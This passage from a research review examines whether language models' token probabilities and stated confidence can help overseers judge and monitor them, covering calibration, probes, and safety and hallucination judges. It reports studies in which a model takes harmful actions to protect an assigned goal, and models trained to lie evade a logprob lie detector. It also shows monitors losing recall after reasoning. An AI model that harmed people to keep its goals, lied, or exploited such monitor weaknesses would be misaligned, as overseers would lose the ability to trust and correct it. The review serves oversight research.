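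The best reply is that their argument describes training that pursues accuracy alone. As Wagner and Abend note, developers usually also penalise a model for moving far from its pretrained probabilities. Suppose the pretrained model is calibrated, each correct answer earns one point, and the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The probabilities that maximise the total then satisfy:

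log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (2p − 1)/β

The table shows the effect for β = 1/3.

| P(yes) before | P(yes) after | P(yes) after, corrected with T = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

In this simple case, training inflates the probabilities but keeps their order, and a single temperature nearly restores them. With a much weaker penalty, such as β = 0.02, a P(yes) of 0.70 would become practically indistinguishable from 1. Real post-training is messier, and the models that Kadavath and colleagues corrected had been rewarded for helpful and harmless replies, not for correct True/False judgements. Still, the calculation shows how a probability can be wrong at face value and keep most of its information. An overseer with labelled cases can fit a correction and test it, but Wagner and Abend's objection still applies when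 there are no labelled cases.

### Is reading a token probability a direct measurement?

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, give reasons to doubt that P(yes) bypasses what a model says and shows what it knows. In one experiment, they compared two ways of testing whether a model knows English grammar. The direct method computed the probability of a whole sentence, such as "Every child has studied", and checked whether it was higher than that of "Every child have studied". The prompted method asked the model whether each sentence was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

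Across four tasks and six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, the direct method nearly always did at least as well as prompting. The two measurements also agreed less as the task and wording moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy's explanation is that answering a question requires a model both to have the relevant knowledge and to be able to report it. A low P(yes) for a correct sentence may therefore reflect a failure to report what the model knows.

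Wagner and Abend reply that the two methods should not give the same numbers. If "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet" in 60% of texts, a good text predictor gives it a probability of 0.60. A good answerer, asked which word is most likely to come next, gives "are" a probability near 1. This explains differences in the size of the probabilities, but not most of the difference in accuracy. In the tasks with two options, Hu and Levy counted a response as correct if the right option had the higher probability, so a response that gives the right option 0.60 is counted as correct, just as one that gives it 1 is.

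Another reason for part of the gap in the grammar test is that a model judging one sentence at a time needs a standard for good English, whereas the direct method only compares two sentences. When the prompt showed both sentences together, accuracy rose for every model that had been above chance.

These models are old, and an overseer usually has no direct method to use instead. No sentence's probability equals the chance that a proof is valid, since it also depends on the sentence's length and wording. The lesson from Hu and Levy's work that still applies is that P(yes) is a response to a question. It gives more detail about that response than the written word does, but it is still affected by the model's difficulties in understanding and answering the question.

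### What a belief would have to do

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann have tried to settle what would count as a belief in a language model. Their earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), argues that even clever prompting cannot produce a response that is independent of the conversation's context. A model can base its response on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so the response may fit that conversation without showing what the model would hold true in others.

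Economists get around a similar problem with people by paying for accurate forecasts. One scheme pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if a claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the probability the person announces. The expected payment is highest when x equals the person's actual credence. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) observe in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a model cannot receive the money and may not care about it. Developers could use the same formula as a training reward, but that would change the model's probabilities instead of revealing what they were before.

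Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs in a model's internal activations, and propose four requirements that a representation can meet to varying degrees. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to have learned. It should be coherent, so that rephrasing a claim leaves the belief unchanged and negating the claim reverses it. It should be uniform, so that the same method of reading it works across subjects. Finally, the model should use it to generate its output.

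P(yes) can be tested against the same requirements. The results of Kadavath and colleagues support its accuracy, and one temperature corrected three evaluations, which is modest evidence of uniformity. Coherence is easy to check. If a judge gives a P(yes) of 0.67 to "Is the solution correct?" and 0.55 to "Is the solution wrong?", the two add up to 1.22, so they cannot both be credences of a coherent judge. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, found that larger models' answers about their beliefs passed consistency checks more often.

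An overseer can run such checks without knowing the right answers, but passing them is not enough, because answers that tracked what most people in the West think would also be largely coherent. Accuracy on a limited set of claims can also mislead. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Probes on one layer correctly classified 83% of scientific statements but only 41% of their negations. The probes had apparently learned a feature that happened to correlate with truth in the training examples.

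Some sceptics hold that a language model cannot have beliefs because all it does is predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text, and whether it does is an empirical question.

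An overseer may not need to know whether P(yes) is a degree of belief. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that reliable estimates of uncertainty can sometimes justify trusting a system without examining its internals. This defence of P(yes) works best where the overseer can test P(yes) on similar cases and the model has no incentive to mislead. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that a lie detector based on logprobs did much worse on models trained to lie than on models merely prompted to lie.

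### Does the probability predict what a model does?

The requirement of use is the hardest for P(yes) to meet. The probability comes at the end of a computation, so it can guide later behaviour only if the resulting word enters the text that the model reads next. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested this case in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*. They gave the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 conflicts in which it could preserve an assigned goal only by causing harm. The model first chose between harm and refusal with a single token, then acted by calling one of two simulated tools.

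In many runs the researchers inserted the first token themselves, so that they could see what followed even a choice the model would rarely make. After a token for the harmful option, the model took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After a token for refusal, it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability that the model samples the harmful token, the overall rate of harmful actions is therefore about:

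0.034 + 0.947w

The token probability predicted the action almost perfectly, but mainly because the token influenced what the model did next. The model generally acted in line with whichever choice appeared in its transcript, even if it had not made that choice. An overseer who reads the probability in a separate conversation, and never puts the answer into the agent's context, cannot expect it to predict the agent's actions as well.

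The agreement weakened when Jaipersaud and Creager placed 94 of the conflicts in fictional scenarios and varied how the model had to respond:

| Setting | Harmful choice or action |
|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful answer token | 37.5% |
| One sentence describing the next action | 47.8% |
| One tool call | 73.8% |
| Mailbox agent, with the facts and the harmful option stated | 45.3% |
| Mailbox agent that must infer which action preserves the goal | 25.4% |
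| Mailbox agent that must also find the facts | 2.8% |

An overseer who relied on the answer token would have predicted about half as many harmful tool calls as occurred, but many times more harm than the last mailbox agent caused. 84% of that agent's runs ended without either the harmful action or a refusal, so its low figure is not evidence of restraint. About one in six of the remaining runs was harmful. The token probabilities were still somewhat useful for ranking, since adding a fictional scenario shifted them towards refusal but roughly preserved which conflicts were most likely to end in harm. These results all come from one model, and Jaipersaud and Creager caution that the near-perfect link between token and action may not extend to agents that act freely.

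Their tokens expressed a choice between actions, whereas a judge's "yes" usually concerns a fact. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how well an agent's actions match its information about facts. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid drawn in text. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move under the estimated belief minus the value of the move the model made, so a gap of zero means that the move fits the belief.

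Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. But the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning, so a more precise representation of the grid does not seem to explain the smaller gap. The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predicted only 45% of unseen moves after reasoning and 29% before it, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

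Okcu and colleagues also asked the model about the grid directly. In three cases it correctly reported a wall in its path and walked into it anyway. These cases are only illustrations, but a larger count fits the same pattern. The model's preferred move changed 682 times during reasoning, and at least one of its six reports about the current state switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases.

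The probabilities of the moves were much better predictors, provided the researchers measured them late enough in the reasoning. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move the model eventually made had an average probability of 0.35. At the last point they measured, the most probable move matched the actual one in all 1,276 decisions they examined. An overseer who wants to know whether an agent will delete a file is therefore likely to learn more from the probability of the delete command just before the agent acts than from the agent's P(yes) on whether the file is important.

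## What does a model report when it states its confidence?

Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model for a probability instead of reading one from its tokens, but this leaves open what the model bases the number on. The number also depends on how the overseer asks for it.

The simplest prompt requests a percentage after the answer. Other prompts offer verbal classes, each tied to a range of probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used ten, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). For questions with fixed options, an overseer can request a likelihood for every option, which also shows how much likelihood the model assigns to the alternatives. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this, and rescaled the likelihoods when they did not add up to 1. *ConfidenceBench*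 (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected the number in its own field of a structured reply, as Qi and colleagues did.

Early work gave reasons both to use these numbers and to distrust them. Lin, Hilton and Evans showed in 2022 that models could express calibrated confidence in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that in models trained on human preferences, stated confidence was often better calibrated than token probabilities. Also in 2023, Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated.

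### Overconfidence and round numbers

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answers and were right 79% of the time. They were also overconfident in a test where they judged answers supplied by the researchers, about half of which were fabricated.

The size and direction of the error in stated confidence depend on difficulty. To vary difficulty alone, Michael and colleagues told the models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They compared the stated probabilities with the true ones from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, but the true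 figure was 92.0%. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

A model's stated confidence can be much less reliable on harder questions. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash stated 94% confidence on average, with a calibration error of 0.06. On the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, it still stated 89%, but the error was 0.51. A confidence cutoff tuned on easier work could therefore let many mistakes through on harder work.

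Stated confidence also clusters on a few values, and an overseer can't rank answers that share the same value. In the life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models. The reasoning models' numbers also followed the true probabilities more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94 against 0.48. But reasoning does not guarantee finer numbers, since the share of multiples of 5% was 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4 and only 18.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Clustering is worst in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked for a percentage, whether or not they are right.

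Some newer models do much better. ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions, including some that a model could only answer by guessing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. They scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average of (q − z)², where q is the stated probability and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would average 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guessing baseline, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

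The Brier score also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, so stating 82.7% every time would have given it about 0.143. Its score of 0.103 shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The one person who took the test, a volunteer with internet access, got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, against 0.208 for always stating 70.5%. Varying the stated confidence therefore improved the volunteer's score far more than Gemini's. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was 0.121 at high effort.

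The format and placement of the request also affect the stated confidence. On trivia questions, the stated confidence of Gemma 3 27B had an AUROC of 0.71 with ten verbal classes, 0.73 with a number from 0 to 100, and 0.68 with a single digit. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.63 between Gemma's ratings when the instructions came before the question and its ratings when they came after the finished answer. An overseer who rewrites the request therefore needs to check the calibration again.

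### Computed on request or stored while answering?

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues then investigated where the rating comes from. One hypothesis is that a model computes its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and the answer. The other is that it assesses the answer while producing it, stores the result, and retrieves it if asked.

The tests mainly used Gemma 3 27B, with written reasoning suppressed. The prompt showed a trivia question and Gemma's own earlier answer, followed by a line break, the instructions for rating confidence, and finally "Confidence:". Because a language model can draw only on earlier tokens, Gemma's activations at the line break can reflect the answer but not the request for a rating. Changing those activations in a way specific to confidence should therefore alter the rating if confidence is already stored there, but not if it is computed on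 request.

The first experiment used steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations. The researchers averaged the activations for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 answers it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence and not accuracy. Adding this pattern at the line break raised the later rating, and subtracting it lowered the rating. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the final colon also worked, but in layers 30 to 35, as one would expect if the information moves from the line break to the colon. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

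In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with uninformative averages, which lowered Gemma's confidence to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at one position at a time. Restoring the line break at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. The partial recovery suggests that the model also keeps this information somewhere other than the line break.

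The activations at the line break might have held only the content of the answer, which later layers could use to work out a rating. The swap experiment tested this by moving those activations from one question to another. Moving activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings controlled for the disruption that any foreign activations would cause. The text of the question and answer stayed the same throughout, so the swapped activations carried a level of confidence.

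Finally, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Blocking its attention to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings with a short prompt but had no effect with the longer one, probably because the information could also travel through the many instruction tokens in between.

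These results are strong evidence for storage in this setting, and most of them held for Qwen 2.5 7B and for Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, removing the information at the line break did not disrupt the rating, apparently because the model's written reasoning also contained it. The prompt also began with a statement that the model would see one of its own earlier answers, which might have encouraged it to evaluate the answer. The experiments therefore show that the models assessed the answer before they were asked for a rating, but not that models assess every answer they give.

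### More than the token probability

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested whether the stored assessment was a summary of how probable the answer's tokens were. Six measures of those probabilities, including the average and lowest logprobs, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

A stated confidence therefore carries information that the answer's token probabilities do not. If it were only a noisier copy of them, neither the activations nor a second rating could predict the variation they leave unexplained. Yet the ratings Gemma gave under the two placements of the instructions predicted about 40% of each other's variance. The average logprob still separated right from wrong answers slightly better than the stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71), but an overseer may learn something from having both.

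The experiments used the probabilities of the words in the answer, such as the name of a city, for comparison. P(yes) on "Is this answer correct?" is a different quantity, which the model computes after reading the answer. P(yes) could therefore depend on the same stored assessment as the stated number, but the experiments did not test that.

A model may also have information about its accuracy that its stated confidence leaves out. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found that the directions in a model's activations that correspond to accuracy and to stated confidence were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal accuracy signal substantially improved calibration, which suggests that much of the error arises when the model turns its assessment into a number.

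### Do models act on what they state?

Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested this by changing the cost of a mistake. The prompt promised one point for a correct answer, a loss of λ points for a wrong one, and nothing for abstaining. If a model's confidence is c, its expected score from answering is:

c − (1 − c)λ

This is positive only when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, the model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to about 91% with a penalty of 10 and about 99% with a penalty of 100.

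Ten models faced penalties of up to 100 points for wrong answers on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is correct, because the penalty does not affect whether an answer is right. But they also kept answering almost every question, and explicitly telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The table shows results for four of the models on Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points divided by 1 + λ, and the last column shows what each model would have scored if software had applied the formula to its stated confidence.

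| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with it | Score from own decisions | Score with the formula applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the formula improved every model's score, but all ten scored below 0, which is what a model would score by always abstaining. The gain on this exam may therefore have come mostly from answering less often. GPQA Diamond gives better evidence that the numbers are useful. The formula raised GPT-5 mini's score there from 0.25 to 0.32, averaged over all penalties, which always abstaining could not have done.

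Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence in a separate request. They were then given the same questions again with the option to abstain. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after the researchers accounted for the token probability of its chosen answer and the question's difficulty.

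The researchers also steered Gemma's activations between low and high confidence, which moved its abstention rate from 66.5% to 7.0%. This shows that an internal confidence signal affects the decision to abstain. But they built the steering pattern from token probabilities, so the evidence linking abstention to the stated number is only correlational.

The two studies are compatible, because a model can skip the questions where its confidence is lowest and still answer far too many. The conditions also differed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues' prompt encouraged caution ("better to be safe than sorry"), and they excluded a Llama model that abstained on only 4% of questions. Even when they told models what confidence level to require, the models applied it poorly. With a required level of only 46%, GPT-4o still abstained about half the time when its confidence, measured from token probabilities,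 was 80%. The first version of the instruction had little effect on Gemma, which needed a reworded one. An overseer who wants a particular cutoff should therefore apply it in software instead of asking the model to apply it.

### Training for honest numbers

Ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers rewards only correctness, so a model loses nothing by stating 99% every time. A proper scoring rule fixes this by giving the best expected score to a truthful probability. The payment scheme that Herrmann and Levinstein discuss is one example. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned such a rule into a training method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence q, and receives this reward, where z is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

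R = z − (q − z)²

Suppose the answer has a probability p of being correct. The expected reward is then:

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q = p, so stating a confidence above or below p lowers the average reward. With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 90% gives 0.27. The first term grows with p, so to maximize the average reward, the model must also choose the answer most likely to be correct.

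Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. Suppose the reward replaced the squared penalty with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that had a 50% chance of being right and said so would have an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. It could get 0 by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that the squared penalty avoids this problem, as do other proper scoring rules with suitably bounded penalties.

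"Beyond Binary Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. Training for correctness alone gave 63.0% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, which means the stated confidence was no better than chance at separating mistakes from correct answers. RLCR gave 62.1% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On six other benchmarks, the calibration error was 0.21 with RLCR and 0.46 with training for correctness alone.

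The remaining problem is partly one of exploration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three recent open-weight models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before this kind of training. Reinforcement learning adjusts only what the model tries. If the model states the value i with probability πᵢ, the adjustment to that value's logit is proportional to:

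πᵢ(uᵢ − J)

Here uᵢ is the expected reward for stating that value and J is the average reward over all values the model might state. A value the model states once in a thousand responses gets a very small training update, however accurate it would have been. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower.

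Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each response is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 60% of its attempts, a correct solution gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The training uses equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns to imitate the reasoning only in correct solutions. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, trained on mathematics and tested on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others.

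| Training | Calibration error, maths | AUROC, maths | Calibration error, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Training therefore makes stated confidence much more useful, but the improvement carries over only partly to new subjects. The method also needs a checker that can tell whether each answer is correct. In the formula, p is the probability that this checker accepts the answer, so if it accepts some wrong answers, the reward favours stating the probability of acceptance rather than of being correct. For a question about the model's own aims, there may be no checker.

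## What does reasoning before the verdict change?

A judge that reasons through a case before answering can catch errors it would miss if it answered directly. The reasoning also changes what the probability at the verdict position measures. Once the judge in the arithmetic example has written that the right total is 46, "No" is almost the only word that fits, so P(yes) mainly measures how well the verdict agrees with the text before it. P(yes) would be just as extreme if the judge had made an arithmetic mistake and argued for the wrong verdict.

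The judge's doubt now lies in which argument it writes. If r stands for a possible reasoning text, the overall chance of a "yes" verdict is:

P(yes | case) = Σᵣ P(r | case) · P(yes | case, r)

Suppose 67 of every 100 texts the judge might write approve the solution and lead to a P(yes) of 0.99, while the other 33 reject it and lead to 0.01. The overall chance of "yes" is 0.67 × 0.99 + 0.33 × 0.01, or about 0.67. But an overseer who reads the probability after a single text sees either 0.99 or 0.01, with no sign that another text might have led to the opposite verdict. The probabilities are saturated, meaning they are so close to 0 or 1 that they no longer separate sure cases from doubtful ones. Wang, Zhang and Choi saw a milder form of saturation when brief explanations narrowed their judges' score distributions.

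### Clamped probabilities in Constitutional AI

Anthropic's researchers encountered saturation as early as 2022. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to be harmless using a language model's judgements in place of human labels. The judge saw a conversation, two possible responses and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the letters A and B as targets for a preference model, which scores responses and supplies the reward for further training.

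When the judge answered directly, these graded targets worked much better than targets rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

In a test of 438 comparisons, reasoning before the verdict made the larger models noticeably better at picking the right response. But the models usually named the preferred option outright in their reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were nearly 0 or 1, and an assistant trained on them learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of the range. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the narrower range for their main results.

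Clamping limits the damage from a confident mistake. A target of 0.99 trains the preference model toward a log-odds gap of 4.6 between the two responses, while a target of 0.60 trains it toward a gap of only 0.41. But clamping does not restore the lost information. Judgements at 0.97 and 0.9999 both become 0.60, so nearly every target ends up at one of two values. As Bai and colleagues noted, graded targets would have required several reasoning texts for each comparison.

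### More accurate verdicts, fewer bad cases caught

Saturation matters most to an overseer who can tolerate very few false alarms. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of saturation on two tasks. In safety detection, the judge decided whether a user's request or a model's response was unsafe. In hallucination detection, it decided whether an answer went beyond the documents supplied with the question.

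The judges included ordinary chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters, and models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. Each judge either answered directly or reasoned first. In both conditions, the researchers supplied the start of the answer field and compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels at the next token. Bad content is always the positive case, and the figures are averages weighted by the size of each test set.

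| Judge | Task | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, after reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Safety | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B | Safety | 80.4% | 80.6% | 31.7% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Safety | 81.9% | 80.2% | 39.9% | 22.3% |
| Lynx-8B, fine-tuned | Hallucination | 71.9% | 83.0% | 46.5% | 35.4% |
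| QwQ-32B | Hallucination | 81.4% | 85.8% | 51.8% | 39.2% |
| K2-Think | Hallucination | 83.1% | 85.7% | 54.4% | 53.3% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of judge and task, but lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19, sometimes only slightly.

The fine-tuned safety classifier shows how both can happen. After reasoning, with the usual cutoff of 0.5, it caught 76.9% of the unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of the safe ones. Reducing false alarms to 1% requires raising the cutoff until about 14 of every 15 disappear. Recall stays high only if the false alarms have lower scores than the correct detections. If the flagged texts were ranked randomly, recall would fall in the same proportion, to roughly 5%. It actually fell to 13.8%, so the saturated probabilities still held only a little information about which flags were doubtful.

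On XSTest, a test of whether classifiers overreact to harmless text, the classifier with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe responses at the usual cutoff but none at the 1% limit. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that limit.

The disadvantage of reasoning shrinks as the overseer accepts more false positives. At a 5% false positive rate, the safety classifier's recall was 46.0% with reasoning and 62.6% without it, while the hallucination detector Lynx-8B did slightly better with reasoning. Reasoning can also help at a 1% false positive rate if the model makes few confident mistakes after reasoning. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19 research, QwQ-32B flagged only 2.4% of well-supported answers at the usual cutoff after reasoning. Its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it.

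### How the probability climbs

Chegini and colleagues tracked how saturation develops by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the probability of "unsafe" at that point. In one example, Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning examined a harmless request. The probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote its reasoning, and the model wrongly flagged the request.

The same rise appeared on average across the false alarms of several judges. Selection explains part of it, since a text counts as a false alarm only if its final probability is above 50%. But selection does not explain why the probabilities rose to near certainty instead of stopping at 60% or 70%. The opening words may commit a model to an answer and make supporting words more likely later. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) proposes this explanation, but its 47 trick questions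 are too few to establish it.

Reasoning also corrected many of Llama-3-8B's false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. After reasoning, it cleared 705 of them and wrongly flagged only 63 that it had previously passed. But it was so confident in the remaining false alarms that no cutoff removes them without also removing many correct detections. An overseer with a strict limit on false alarms can therefore be worse off after the model reasons, even though there are fewer of them.

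### Stated confidence and a simple average

A model can reason its way to a verdict and still write "70%", so its stated confidence might not saturate. Chegini and colleagues tested this by asking QwQ-32B for a safety verdict and a number from 0 to 100. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate for these numbers and for the token probabilities from the same replies.

| Signal | Direct | After reasoning |
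|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Reasoning made stated confidence more useful and token probabilities less useful, which left the two nearly equal on average. An overseer who can only get a reasoned answer therefore loses little on average by relying on stated confidence. The results varied widely between test sets, though. After reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing at the 1% limit on four of the nine sets, but on OpenAI's moderation set it caught 29.0%, against 6.7% for the token probability.

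The two signals ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Stated confidence does badly under strict limits on false alarms, probably because it clusters on round numbers. If 3% of safe texts get the highest value, no cutoff can catch anything while keeping false alarms at 1%.

Asking the judge to be stricter helped somewhat. When the prompt told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall after reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, a set of real user requests. Direct answers, given without reasoning, still did better overall.

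The more effective remedy was to run the judge with and without reasoning and average the two probabilities with equal weight. The direct answer then helps rank the texts that the reasoning flags. Suppose an unsafe text scores 0.99 after reasoning and 0.60 in a direct answer, while a safe text that the reasoning wrongly flags scores 0.99 and 0.20. The averages are about 0.80 and 0.60, so a cutoff of 0.70 separates the two texts.

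In the safety tests on five ordinary chat models, the average was at most about one point less accurate than the better method, and its recall was within about three points of the better method's. On CovidQA, it raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, above either method alone. It adds little compute, because the direct answer needs only one more run of the model and no generated text. But Chegini and colleagues do not report the average for the fine-tuned safety classifier, whose recall fell more with reasoning than that of any other judge they tested.

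### Certain verdicts on mixed evidence

A judge can also give a saturated probability despite contrary evidence that it is able to detect. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu gave the judges four possible verdicts, including "conflicting". The test included 150 claims that the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC labels as conflicting, each supplied with the dataset's own evidence. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about prolonged use of N-95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three judges returned "refutes" with an average stated confidence of 0.96.

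Four newer judges labelled between 21% and 48% of these conflicting claims "supports" or "refutes", using a prompt that explained at length when to choose "conflicting" and gave three worked examples of it. With a neutral prompt that only briefly defined the four labels, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

The verdict's token probability, measured after the model had written its reasoning, did not help identify wrong verdicts. Across 279 replies from gpt-oss-120b, it had a median of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In this run the model gave one-sided verdicts on 57 conflicting claims, and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens for those verdicts.

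To find out whether judges had failed to notice the conflict, Xu showed each of them the evidence again in a new conversation and asked whether it contained both material support and material refutation. The judge had to quote a passage for each side it reported. Xu counted this probe as valid only for judges that met certain conditions, including recognising a conflict in at least 70% of the cases they had themselves labelled conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met the conditions, but gpt-oss-120b and Mistral Small 4 did not, so the probe can't show whether those two had missed the conflict.

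GPT-5.6 Terra recognised mixed evidence in 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had ruled one way, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. On claims where they had correctly ruled one way, they reported mixed evidence only 8% and 12% of the time, respectively, so they were not simply agreeing with whatever the question suggested. The probe shows that the judges could identify the conflict when asked, but not that they took it into account while producing the original verdicts.

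In a stricter test, each judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then gave a verdict with its own list in the prompt. The table shows how many conflicting claims the judge still ruled on one way, and how often its list had included evidence pointing the other way.

| Judge | One-sided verdicts | Its own list held opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
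| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
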